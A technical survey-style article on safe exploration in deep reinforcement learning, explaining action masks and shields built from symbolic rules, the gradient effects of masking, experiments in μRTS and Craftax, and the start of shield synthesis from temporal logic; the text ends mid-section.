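# Safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning with action masks and shields built from symbolic safety rules

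## The basics of safe exploration, action masks and shields

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards for the results. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to choose the actions. Safe exploration is the problem of keeping such an agent from doing damage while it learns. One family of methods uses a separate piece of software to check each action against explicit rules before it takes effect, and to remove or replace any action that breaks them. Researchers call this software an action mask or a shield, depending on how it determines whether an action is allowed.

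### How an agent learns, and why it does harm

The standard model of the task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ giving the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward function. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. At each step $t$ the agent observes the state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$. Training aims at a high expected return, the sum

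$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

in which the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its face value.

The policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the function, here a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$, that gives each action a probability in the current state. Policy-gradient methods adjust $\theta$ directly. The agent plays some episodes, and the algorithm then moves $\theta$ a little way along

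$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, G_t\Big],$$

where $J$ is the expected return and $G_t$ is the return from step $t$ onwards. Actions that preceded high returns gain probability at the expense of the others.

Large steps of this kind can wreck a policy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced, keeps them small. It takes the ratio $\rho_t$ between the new and the old probability of the action taken, and maximises the average of

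$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big).$$

The advantage $\hat{A}_t$ estimates how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in that state. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, raising a good action's probability by more than a fifth in one round of updates doesn't increase the objective any further.

Q-learning instead estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action, which is the expected return from taking $a$ in $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. The agent then picks the action with the highest value, except for occasional random choices that help it gather new information.

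All these methods learn that an action is bad by taking it or a similar one. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a factory robot arm learning to assemble widgets. At first it may flail at random and hit people working nearby. Ray, Achiam and Amodei point out in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that such mistakes rarely mattered while nearly all training took place in simulators, but will matter a good deal if training moves into the real world. The danger can remain after training, since a policy that maximises reward is not guaranteed to avoid harm.

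### Infeasible actions and unsafe actions

An infeasible action is one that the rules of the task do not permit in the current state, whether or not it does harm. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives the example of trying to buy an item in the video game Dota 2 without enough gold. The game discards the command, and the agent wastes a move. In a game with 1,837,080 possible actions, most of them infeasible at any given moment, an untrained agent wastes nearly all of its moves.

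An unsafe action violates the safety specification now, or makes a later violation possible or too likely. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a car heading towards a cliff. The car carries out the command to keep going, and for a while nothing bad happens. But it has to slow down long before the edge, because past a certain point no command can keep it from going over.

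Identifying an infeasible action requires the rules and the current state, while identifying an unsafe one usually also requires predicting what can happen next. The literature does not always distinguish the two terms. Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also use "infeasible" for unsafe, unethical and otherwise undesirable actions, and *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) describes masks as excluding actions that are "irrelevant, unavailable or unsafe".

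### Penalties, cost budgets and blocking

The simplest way to discourage an action is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the agent takes it. OpenAI imagines a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the trips pay well enough, reckless driving earns the most, so the agent will learn to drive recklessly. Ray and colleagues point out that the designer cannot check beforehand which size of penalty will give the desired degree of safety, and that even a penalty that eventually leads to a safe policy doesn't keep the agent safe while it is learning.

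Huang and Ontañón showed how hard it can be to choose the size of a penalty when they trained agents to harvest resources in a small strategy game and penalised infeasible commands. On the smallest map, the agent's average score was zero with a penalty of 1 per infeasible command, 30 with a penalty of 0.1, and 40 with a penalty of 0.01. On the next larger map, no penalty they tried produced a score above 0.5. The infeasible commands were useless rather than harmful, so the experiment doesn't directly test penalties for harm, but someone who sets a penalty for collisions also has to guess its size.

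Constrained optimization replaces the guess with a budget. The environment reports a cost, separate from the reward, each time something unsafe happens, and the learner has to solve

$$\max_\theta J_r(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\theta) \le d,$$

where $J_r$ is the expected return, $J_c$ the expected cost per episode and $d$ the budget. The usual technique is the Lagrangian method, which turns this into a single objective, $J_r(\theta) - \lambda\,(J_c(\theta) - d)$, with a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$. The policy parameters move so as to raise the objective, and $\lambda$ moves so as to lower it. In practice, then, $\lambda$ grows while costs exceed the budget and shrinks while they stay under it. It is the collision fine again, except that the algorithm now sets the amount and the designer only has to name an acceptable number of collisions. The method has the further attraction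 of needing no model of the environment and no written rules, only the cost signal. It remains a standard point of comparison: *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) tests against Lagrangian versions of PPO and other algorithms, and reports results at the "commonly used" budget of 25.

Such a learner still commits violations, partly by design. Ray and colleagues used a budget of 25 in an episode of 1,000 steps, which allows one unsafe step in every 40. Because the budget limits an average, one episode may go far over it if others stay under. Violations also occur because $\lambda$ is adjusted in response to costs the agent has already incurred. Ray and colleagues write that learners of this type "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them". By the end of training on their benchmark of 18 simulated robot tasks, PPO with a Lagrangian penalty exceeded the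 budget by less than 3 per cent of plain PPO's excess. Averaged over the whole of training, however, it still incurred costs at about a quarter of plain PPO's rate (and earned about a quarter of the return).

According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the delay in $\lambda$ also makes training swing between violations and excessive caution, because the multiplier first punishes too little and then overshoots. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller from control engineering to damp these swings. Training is also not guaranteed to converge to the budget. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), one variant of PPO-Lagrangian exceeded all three budgets tried on a single task, with a final cost of 33.8 against a limit of 15 and 40.7 against a limit of 25.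 This is weak evidence about the method in general, since two of the three settings had only one training run each.

Blocking forbidden actions before they reach the environment removes the need to learn from violations. An action mask is a list with one entry per action that sets the probability of forbidden actions to zero before the agent chooses. A shield blocks or replaces unsafe actions at run time. It is computed, usually with a model of the environment, from a safety specification, which is a formal statement of what must never happen. A shield can block actions by supplying a mask, but a mask can also be built without a shield, for example from the rules of a board game.

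Blocking unsafe actions requires prior knowledge, because somebody has to supply at least an approximate model of when each action is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues call this the main downside of their approach. They think it is unavoidable, which seems right for an agent that must never make a given mistake even once.

### From observation to permitted action

Take a car that moves on a grid of streets, one cell per step, with four actions: forward, left, right and wait. Its observation is a camera image, which here shows a parked van ahead and a wall on the left.

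Rules about vans and walls apply to propositions, not pixels. A proposition is a statement about the current state that is either true or false, such as "there is an obstacle ahead". The labelling function maps an observation to the truth values of the propositions. In this case it should return *true* for an obstacle ahead, *true* for one on the left and *false* for one on the right.

Each action has a precondition, a logical formula over the propositions that must hold for the action to be permitted. The rule check evaluates the four formulas and writes the results into a mask. The policy network has meanwhile given each action a probability. As *No Prior Mask* (2023) sets out, a policy-gradient agent gives forbidden actions probability zero and rescales the rest so that they again add up to one:

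| Action | Precondition | Mask entry | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| forward | no obstacle ahead | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| left | no obstacle on the left | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| right | no obstacle on the right | 1 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| wait | none | 1 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

The agent then draws its action from the last column. An agent trained by Q-learning would take whichever of "right" and "wait" had the higher value. The rescaling also changes the gradient used to train the policy.

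Preconditions like these cover only the current step. Suppose the car has momentum. It moves three cells per step, and braking lowers its speed by one cell per step before it moves. The van is ahead, with four free cells in between and no room to turn. If the car keeps its speed, it moves three cells without a collision, but only one free cell is left. Even if it brakes in the next step, it moves two cells and hits the van. If it brakes immediately, it moves two cells, then one, and stops with one cell to spare. A check for collisions in the current step would allow the car to keep its speed, but a shield would reject that action. The shield needs an abstraction, a simplified model of the environment that keeps only what matters for safety, which here is the speed, the free distance and how the brakes work. It uses this model to solve a game against the environment and compute the winning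 region, the set of states from which the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does. It then permits only actions that keep the agent inside this region.

Every stage assumes that the labels are correct. If the vision network overlooks the van, "obstacle ahead" comes out false and the rule check permits the crash, even though the check itself works perfectly. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in *Communications of the ACM*, likewise explains that a shield can ensure that the agent never reaches a state marked "collision", but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. Symbol grounding is the task of obtaining a labelling function whose outputs match the meanings of the symbols in the rules. Han and colleagues observe that most earlier work took such a function as given. In their own test case, the agent sees a Sudoku as an image.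 It is easy to state the rule that a 1 can go in the top left cell only if neither neighbour already holds a 1, but applying it requires reading the digits. They train a network to do so from reports of broken rules.

The rules must also be correct. A rule set that does not mention cyclists will allow the car to turn into one. Rules can also be too strict. If they forbid every action in some state, nobody can compute a shield for it, and the overview recommends lowering the safety requirement where possible. Finally, the model must match the world. On ice the car needs more than three cells to stop, so a shield computed for dry road will let it drive too fast.

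If the labelling function often reports vans that are not there, or the model underestimates the brakes, the agent becomes slow and may not finish its task. The opposite errors, missing a van or overestimating the brakes, let harmful actions through, and no later step will catch them.

### Where masks and shields come from

Action masks developed in game-playing agents as a practical convenience. In *StarCraft II* (2017), Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues released a learning environment for that video game with roughly 300 kinds of command. Many are unavailable at any given moment; an agent cannot order a move, for example, unless it has selected a unit. The environment therefore sent a list of available commands with each observation, and their agents masked out the others and rescaled the probabilities of those that remained. The mask applied only to the kind of command, not to its arguments,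 such as the target on the screen. *Gym-μRTS* (2021) found, in a simpler game, that a partial mask of this sort made little difference, while a full mask improved performance considerably. When Huang and Ontañón looked for a theoretical account of masking in 2020, they found none, only a few sentences of description in papers on other subjects.

Shields come from hardware verification. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) deals with reactive systems, which respond to inputs continuously and cannot pause, and whose designs are often too complex to prove correct. Its example is a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The two lights must never both be green, both must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green may not switch from one road to the other without a phase in which both are red. The shield reads the controller's output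 and corrects it when it would break one of these rules. The controller and shield together must always obey the rules (correctness), and the shield must change the output only when necessary and as little as possible (minimum interference). Earlier enforcement methods stopped the program or held back its actions, neither of which is an option for a traffic light.

This scheme works regardless of what produces the output, so a learning agent can replace the controller. Bloem and Könighofer, with Alshiekh and colleagues, applied shields to learning agents in 2017 and tested them on grid worlds, a simulated car, a water tank and the Atari game Seaquest. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* likens the approach to supervisory control theory, in which a high-level controller disables some actions of a lower-level one, and cites a related 2018 method by Fulton and Platzer that relies on a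 theorem prover.

In the Seaquest experiment, the agent steered a submarine using only images of the screen. The shield also needed the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers on board, which it got from the simulator's internal state. The experiment therefore tested the shield with labels that were guaranteed to be correct, whereas a car with a camera has no such guarantee.

Shielding is still rarely used in everyday reinforcement learning. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) attribute this to a lack of software and the expertise needed for modelling. They offer a Python library that computes the shield and gives the agent an action mask at every step. Users still supply the model of the environment, except for a set of grid worlds where the software generates it, and they write the function that maps each observation to a state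 of that model.

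## How an action mask changes a policy and its training

A policy network does not output probabilities directly. For each action it outputs a number of any size, the logit, and the softmax function then turns the logits $l_1, \dots, l_n$ into probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s) = \frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{l_j}}.$$

An action mask changes the logits before the softmax. Wherever the mask has a zero, the program replaces the logit with a large negative number; Huang and Ontañón use $-10^8$. The computer rounds the exponential of this number to zero, so the forbidden action adds nothing to the softmax's denominator and the other probabilities rise.

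*Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (Stappert, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) writes the same operation with minus infinity instead of the large number. The difference matters when a mask forbids every action. With minus infinity, the softmax divides zero by zero and returns no usable probabilities. With $-10^8$ everywhere, all the logits are equal, so the agent picks a forbidden action uniformly at random, without an error message. A program that relies on a mask for safety has to check for this case separately.

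### The gradient of a masked policy

Huang and Ontañón illustrate the effect on training with a task that consists of a single decision among four actions, $a_0$ to $a_3$, each of which earns a reward of 1. The four logits are all 1.0, so without a mask each action has a probability of 0.25. Suppose the agent picks $a_0$. Policy-gradient training then moves the logits along the derivative of $\log \pi_\theta(a_0 \mid s)$, multiplied by the return, which here is 1. For a softmax, the derivative with respect to the logit of any action $a$ is

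$$\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(a_0 \mid s)}{\partial l_a} = \mathbf{1}[a = a_0] - \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[a = a_0]$ is 1 for the chosen action and 0 for the others. The chosen action gains, and every other action loses in proportion to its probability. Forbidding $a_2$ changes the numbers as follows:

| | $a_0$ (chosen) | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without a mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
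| Gradient without a mask | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Probability with $a_2$ masked | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Gradient with $a_2$ masked | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

The gradient for $a_2$ is zero because the program has overwritten its logit, so the result no longer depends on the network's original value. Masking therefore rescales the probabilities and also stops the forbidden action's logit from receiving any update in that state. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) points out that a permitted action loses probability when it turns out badly, but a forbidden one does not. Masked training does not discourage the network from favouring forbidden actions, which becomes a problem once somebody removes the mask.

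The policy gradient theorem requires the action probabilities to be a differentiable function of the network's parameters. Huang and Ontañón prove that this still holds when a mask from outside the network is applied, by treating the mask as one more layer. In any given state, this layer leaves the logit of a permitted action unchanged and replaces the logit of a forbidden action with the constant $-10^8$. The identity and constant functions are both differentiable, and so is the softmax, so the masked probabilities $\pi'_\theta$ are differentiable in $\theta$. The usual policy gradient formula, with $\pi'_\theta$ in place of $\pi_\theta$, therefore gives the true gradient of the masked policy's expected return.

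The argument requires that the mask depend only on the state, not on the parameters being trained, and that the agent sample its actions from $\pi'_\theta$. It still holds if the mask is wrong, but training only improves the policy within the limits the mask sets, so the agent cannot learn to take the best action if the mask excludes it.

Stappert and colleagues trained agents to reorder stock for a warehouse, using two masks built from a standard rule of thumb, which is to order enough to bring stock and pending deliveries up to a fixed level. One mask permitted only orders close to the rule's suggestion, and the other only orders at least as large. When a lost sale cost four times as much as storing an item for one period, both masks lowered the average cost, from 5.33 to between 5.06 and 5.16. When a lost sale cost no more than storage, the masks raised the average cost from 2.11 to 2.19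 and 2.20, and the gap widened when delivery times were random. The rule of thumb approaches the optimum only as lost sales become very expensive. An overly strict safety rule also makes the agent perform worse, and training cannot reveal this because the agent never tries the actions the rule excludes.

### Sampling with the mask and updating without it

A programmer can easily apply the mask when the agent picks an action but forget it when computing the update. Huang and Ontañón call this naive masking. In the four-action example, the agent draws only from $a_0$, $a_1$ and $a_3$, but the update follows the gradient for the unmasked policy. Averaged over the three possible choices, that update lowers the logit of $a_2$ by 0.25 and raises each of the others by about 0.08. The correct masked gradient averages to zero here because all the permitted actions are equally good. Training on advantages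 instead of raw returns removes this drift on average if the estimates are accurate, but individual updates still push the forbidden logit up and down.

PPO compares the new and old probabilities of each action several times before it collects new data. Both probabilities have to come from the masked policy, so the program has to store each state's mask along with the action.

The same mistake can occur in training large language models, where the "action" is the next word or word fragment. Many systems sample it only from the most probable candidates, which amounts to masking the rest. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, states that the usual practice of ignoring this truncation in the update gives the old and new policies different sets of actions and destabilises training. DeepSeek's developers therefore save the masks during sampling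 and apply them again in the update. A shield that replaces an action after the policy has chosen it can cause a similar mismatch if the learner does not account for the replacement.

### Penalties and masks in a strategy game

In μRTS, a small strategy game, Huang and Ontañón compared four ways of handling infeasible actions and also varied the size of the penalty for choosing them. A worker earns 1 point for harvesting a resource and another for bringing it back to base, and a game lasts at most 200 steps. A command has eight components, including the unit that acts, the type of action, its direction and the target of an attack. On the largest map, 24 by 24 cells, there are about three billion possible commands. To keep the problem manageable, the network outputs a separate set of logits for each component, 1,188 in all.

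The mask covered only two of the eight components, the acting unit and the attack target, so masked agents could still issue infeasible commands by combining an action type with the wrong parameters. It still removed most of the difficulty, because usually only two units can take orders, and an agent that picks a cell at random has a 0.125 probability of finding one of them on the smallest map and about 0.003 on the largest.

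For each setting, they trained four agents with PPO for 500,000 steps. The table gives the average return per game at the end of training. The penalty column shows the best result among four penalty sizes, including zero.

| Map | Penalty (best of four) | Masking | Naive masking | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 59.6 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
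| 16 × 16 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 | 17.4 |

With the mask, agents reached a return of 40 on every map, after 9 per cent of the training time on the smallest and 18 per cent on the largest. On the 10 × 10 map, they found their first reward after about 250 steps, little more than one game. Without the mask, agents took between 30 and 70 times as long to find a first reward on that map, and then did not go on to improve.

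The size of the penalty cannot be the whole explanation, because a penalty of zero failed as well. On the 16 × 16 map, agents without any penalty spent about 185 of their 200 moves giving orders to cells with no unit in them. With a penalty of 1, agents on the two middle maps learned to avoid such orders but harvested almost nothing. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, attribute the poor record of penalties to mixing a fixed fact, whether an action is permitted, into a noisy reward signal.

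The case against naive masking is weaker than one might expect from the theory. Its return equalled that of correct masking on two maps, fell slightly short on the largest, and was much higher on the smallest, because at least one agent learned to cross the map and harvest the resources on the other side. However, on the largest map naive masking took 49 per cent of the training time to reach a return of 40, and throughout the experiment each round of updates changed the policy far more than under correct masking. Huang and Ontañón suspect that such large changes would hurt performance on harder tasks, but they did not test this.

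Stappert and colleagues found an even larger difference outside games. In their task, a company must keep its electricity consumption below 1.24 and may switch off its air conditioning at most three times a day to do so. The agent decides every 15 minutes and learns only at the end of the day whether it succeeded. After a million training steps, the unmasked agent failed on all 100 test days, even with perfect forecasts of consumption. An agent whose mask permitted switching off only when forecast consumption was at least 1.0 succeeded on all 100 days with perfect forecasts, and on 17 with the least accurate ones.

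An untrained policy switches off about every other time, so it uses up its three chances to switch off in the first hour and a half of the day, long before it can learn anything from the peak. But the mask also supplied much of the solution. Masks with a threshold of 0.6 or less didn't help, and the best results came with a threshold of 1.2, just under the limit. The experiment is better evidence about the value of good advice than about the effect of removing infeasible actions.

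### How unmasked training suppresses actions the agent will need

Wasted moves are one reason agents without a mask learn slowly. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) identify another in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, using the example of a corridor with a staircase at the far end. The action "descend" works only on the staircase. While the agent is still learning to walk down the corridor, it often tries "descend" where there are no stairs. Nothing happens, and walking on would have been better, so each update makes "descend" a little less likely. Because the same network weights produce the logits in every state, these updates also lower the logit of "descend" on the staircase, where the agent has never been. When the agent finally gets there, it hardly ever tries "descend", even though no other action would take it further.

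Their analysis looks at the last layer of the network. The earlier layers turn a state $s$ into a list of numbers, the features $\phi(s)$, and the logit of action $a$ is the product $z_a(s) = \phi(s)^\top w_a$, where $w_a$ is a list of weights belonging to that action. The analysis treats the features as fixed. One expected gradient step then changes the weights by

$$\Delta w_a = \eta\, \mathbb{E}_s\big[\pi(a \mid s)\, A(s,a)\, \phi(s)\big],$$

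where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $A(s,a)$ is the advantage and the average runs over the states the agent visits. Suppose that $a$ is forbidden in all of these states and has a negative advantage there. In a state $s^*$ that the agent has not yet reached, and where $a$ is permitted, the step then lowers the logit of $a$ by

$$\kappa = \eta\, \phi(s^*)^\top\, \mathbb{E}_s\big[\pi(a \mid s)\, |A(s,a)|\, \phi(s)\big].$$

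Zabounidis and colleagues state two conditions for suppression. The dominance condition is that in every visited state the forbidden action is worse, by some margin, than the best permitted one. The alignment condition is that $\kappa$ is positive, which means that the features of the new state point in broadly the same direction as the weighted average of the features of the visited states. A network that represents the staircase in much the same way as the corridor satisfies it. Under these conditions, the probability of $a$ in the new state after $T$ gradient steps obeys

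$$\pi_T(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of actions, so the action's initial probability is $1/n$, and $K_T$ is the sum of the reductions $\kappa$ up to step $T$. The bound holds only until the agent first reaches $s^*$.

The proof uses the fact that the logit updates in any state sum to zero, because the advantages average to zero under the policy. The logits of the other actions therefore cannot all fall with that of $a$. Let $\sigma_j$ be the total change in the logit of action $j$ at $s^*$. Since these changes sum to zero and the exponential function is convex, the sum of the terms $e^{\sigma_j}$ is at least $n$. All logits start out equal and $\sigma_a = -K_T$, so the probability of $a$, which is $e^{\sigma_a}$ divided by that sum, is at most $e^{-K_T}/n$. In a game with 43 actions, "descend" starts at 1/43, or 0.023, and a $K_T$ of 5.5 brings it below one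 in ten thousand.

The preprint's argument has a gap. For the logit to fall, the forbidden action must be worse than the policy's average, but the dominance condition guarantees only that it is worse than the best permitted action. An untrained agent surrounded by monsters may mostly choose permitted actions that get it hurt. A forbidden command that does nothing is then better than average, so the update makes it more likely. The argument holds once the policy mostly chooses good actions, because its average is then close to the value of the best permitted action.

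The bound falls exponentially in $K_T$, but not necessarily in the number of training steps. Each $\kappa$ contains the probability of the forbidden action in the visited states, so the reductions get smaller as that probability falls. The bound decays exponentially in the number of steps only while the reductions stay above some fixed size.

Many training programs add an entropy bonus, a small bonus for keeping the policy random. In the published version of their paper, Zabounidis and colleagues conclude that this bonus acts too late to prevent suppression. It has no direct effect on states the agent has not visited, and it starts to work against suppression only when the agent reaches them, by which time the suppressed action's probability is already very small.

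### Suppression and recovery in Craftax and MiniHack

They tested the theory in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions and nine floors. Usually between five and eight actions are permitted, and a forbidden one only uses up a turn. "Descend" is permitted only when the agent is standing on a ladder leading down and has killed at least eight monsters on that floor. The second environment, MiniHack Corridor-5, has 11 actions and a series of rooms whose doors the agent must open.

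In Craftax without a mask, the probability of "descend" in states where it was permitted fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million steps. It stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million steps. The probability of "open door" in MiniHack fell from 0.09 to below 0.001. With an oracle mask, which is computed from the true state of the game, both probabilities stayed between about 0.5 and 1.

To check the alignment condition, Zabounidis and colleagues measured the correlation between the network's features in states where an action was permitted and in states where it was forbidden. With an oracle mask, the correlation was between 0.8 and 1. In unmasked training, it eventually fell to about 0.3 for "descend". Recovery seems to depend on the features becoming less similar. In one set of unmasked runs, the network also learned to predict which actions were permitted. The probability of "descend"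 in these runs jumped back above 0.1 after 125 to 150 million steps, just as the correlation dropped from 0.75 to 0.3.

Suppression lasted for perhaps a seventh of the billion training steps, and the unmasked agents had nearly caught up by the end. The table shows average returns in Craftax for three kinds of network, the last of which combines a transformer layer with recurrent layers. The final column shows returns for agents that used a learned prediction of the mask instead of the true mask during testing.

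| Network | No mask at any time | Oracle mask in training and testing | Oracle mask in training only | Oracle mask in training, predicted mask in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 26.9 | 30.4 | −0.9 | 28.6 |
| Recurrent | 36.7 | 38.3 | −0.9 | 36.4 |
| Hybrid | 43.9 | 45.6 | −0.9 | 43.2 |

Training the hybrid network without a mask lowered its score by 1.7 points out of 45.6, little more than the variation between runs. In Craftax-Classic, a smaller version of the game, it did slightly better without the mask, at 19.2 against 18.9. In MiniHack its final return was 1.0 either way, but it needed 84 per cent of the training time to reach that return without a mask and 63 per cent with one. Leaving out the mask therefore mainly slowed learning.

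In μRTS, by contrast, unmasked agents on the larger maps learned almost nothing, most likely because they trained for much less time. Huang and Ontañón stopped after 500,000 steps, while the Craftax agents had a billion. The μRTS agents were also less likely to find a valid action by chance. A random choice in Craftax is permitted at least one time in ten, whereas on the largest μRTS map only one cell in about 300 holds a unit that can take orders. Unmasked training apparently recovers if it runs long enough and the agent reaches the rare states often enough, but few tasks outside a simulator allow a billion attempts.

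Comparing final returns also leaves out the harm an agent does during training, which matters most for safe exploration. Early in training, the unmasked Craftax agents chose a permitted action in fewer than 15 per cent of their steps. This did little harm because nearly all the forbidden actions were merely infeasible. If those actions had been harmful, an agent that ended up with 43.9 points would have done damage in most of its steps for millions of steps.

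### Taking the mask away

Removing the oracle mask after training caused the drop from 45.6 to −0.9 in the table. Every achievement in Craftax is worth at least 1 point, and each lost point of health subtracts 0.1, so −0.9 is the score of an agent that achieves nothing and loses nine points of health. In MiniHack, the return fell from 0.9–1.0 to 0.1–0.3.

This happens because the gradient for a masked action is zero. When the agent is on a ladder and "descend" leads to reward, training raises the action's logit there and also in other states, because their features are so similar. Without a mask, failed attempts in those states would lower the logit again, but the mask prevents such attempts. Zabounidis and colleagues found that the masked network gave "descend" a probability of 0.3 to 0.5 in states where it was forbidden. This has no effect while the mask is on, but once it is removed, the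 agent spends much of its time trying to descend where there is no ladder.

Huang and Ontañón's agents lost less when the mask was removed, keeping between 43 and 84 per cent of their return. On the larger maps they still wasted most of their moves, sending about 130 to 165 commands per game to cells without a unit. One reason for the smaller loss may be that their mask covered only part of each command, so the agents had to learn the rest by trial and error. Another may be that in μRTS the base and the first worker start every game in the same place, so a fixed preference for certain cells works fairly well, whereas in Craftax the set of permitted actions changes constantly.

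Users can easily remove a mask by accident. Stable-Baselines3's *Maskable PPO*, a widely used implementation of Huang and Ontañón's method, applies the mask automatically during training. After training, the user has to pass the mask to the policy at every step, and the program runs without an error or warning if the user forgets. According to the documentation, the library's ordinary evaluation functions also do not handle masks properly, so users need special versions. If the mask keeps the agent safe, it has to remain part of the system for as long as the agent operates.

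### Predicting which actions are permitted

An oracle mask may not be available once the agent leaves the simulator. Computing one can also be too slow: in engineering design, as Reboul and colleagues note, checking whether a single change is permissible may take extensive simulations. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore train the network to predict the mask itself, which they call feasibility classification. They add one small output per action to the shared layers. It estimates the probability that the action is permitted in the current state, and the program treats any value above 0.5 as permission. The training objective becomes

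$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}},$$

in which the second term measures the errors of these predictions against the true mask, and $\lambda$, set to 10, determines how much they count. The oracle mask stays in place throughout training. Because the prediction task shares its layers with the policy, it also forces the network to represent states with and without a ladder differently. The correlation between their features fell to about 0.4.

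Not all prediction errors matter equally. If the predictor wrongly forbids an action that the policy would never choose, nothing changes, but if it wrongly forbids the policy's favourite, the agent does something else. The loss function takes this into account by weighting each action by

$$\pi(a \mid s)\, \big|\log \pi^{\text{oracle}}(a \mid s) - \log \pi^{\text{pred}}(a \mid s)\big|,$$

where $\pi^{\text{oracle}}$ is the policy under the true mask and $\pi^{\text{pred}}$ the policy under the predicted one. For this calculation, forbidden actions get a logit of −20 instead of minus infinity, so that the logarithms stay finite. The weighting made a large difference. With the hybrid network and predicted masks, agents reached a return of 43.2 in Craftax, compared with 21.2 for a standard loss that gives every action the same weight.

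A return of 43.2 is far better than −0.9, but agents that had never used a mask scored 43.9. Combining the mask and the predictor therefore has no benefit if only the final return matters and mistakes during a billion training steps are harmless. The mask did not improve the predictor either. In a separate test, agents that learned to predict the mask while training without one did as well under predicted masks as agents that had trained with the oracle. The combination does prevent infeasible actions during training and produce an agent that can work without the oracle. The agent's predictions are also explicit, so people can inspect and correct them. If the oracle remains available, learning to predict the mask also improves the policy, raising its return from 45.6 to 48.8 with the hybrid network.

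The predictor was about 99 per cent accurate. In Craftax, labelling every action forbidden would already be more than 80 per cent accurate, because so few actions are permitted. If accuracy was counted per action, a mask with 43 entries contains a mistake in up to two of every five steps. Wrongly permitting an action in Craftax usually just wastes a turn, so the return is weak evidence of how such a predictor would perform as a safety device, where one wrong permission can cause an accident.

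The predictor's task was also easier than it would be in a car with a camera. Zabounidis and colleagues wrote the preconditions of all 43 actions by hand and evaluated them on the game's internal state, so the predictor had a correct label for every action in every training state. The Craftax agents observed a list of 8,268 numbers instead of images. These encoded, among other things, the type of block in each nearby cell and how much wood, stone and iron the agent was carrying, so the input already contained much of the labelling function's output. Zabounidis and colleagues expect that noisy or incomplete labels would make the predictor worse, and caution that the features may behave differently with pixel input.

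## Computing a shield from a temporal-logic specification

The preconditions in an action mask describe only the current state. In the Sudoku experiments of Han and colleagues, the agent may write a digit in a cell if that digit does not yet appear in the same row or column. Suppose a 3×3 board takes the digits 1 to 3, and its top row contains 1, 2 and then an empty cell. Writing a 3 in the bottom right corner is legal if the bottom row and the right-hand column contain no 3. But it leaves no legal digit for the top right cell, because 1 and 2 are in its row and 3 is now in its column. The agent may still have legal moves elsewhere, but once only that cell is left, the mask forbids every action.

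The car heading for the cliff has the same problem, because no single command is harmful until it is too late to brake. To exclude such commands in time, an algorithm turns the safety specification and the abstraction into a game between the agent and its environment and solves it before training starts.

### Rules about sequences of states

Linear temporal logic (LTL) extends propositional logic with operators that refer to later steps. A formula is true or false of a trace, which is an infinite sequence of steps together with the propositions that hold at each one. A proposition on its own refers to the first step. The operator X ("next") requires a formula to hold at the next step, G ("globally") at every step, and F ("eventually") at some step. U ("until") requires one formula to hold until another does.

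Alshiekh and colleagues introduce the notation with the formula

$$G(r \lor X g).$$

Let $r$ mean "the road ahead is clear" and $g$ mean "the car is braking". The part in brackets is true if the road is clear now or the car brakes at the next step, and G means that this must hold at every step of the trace.

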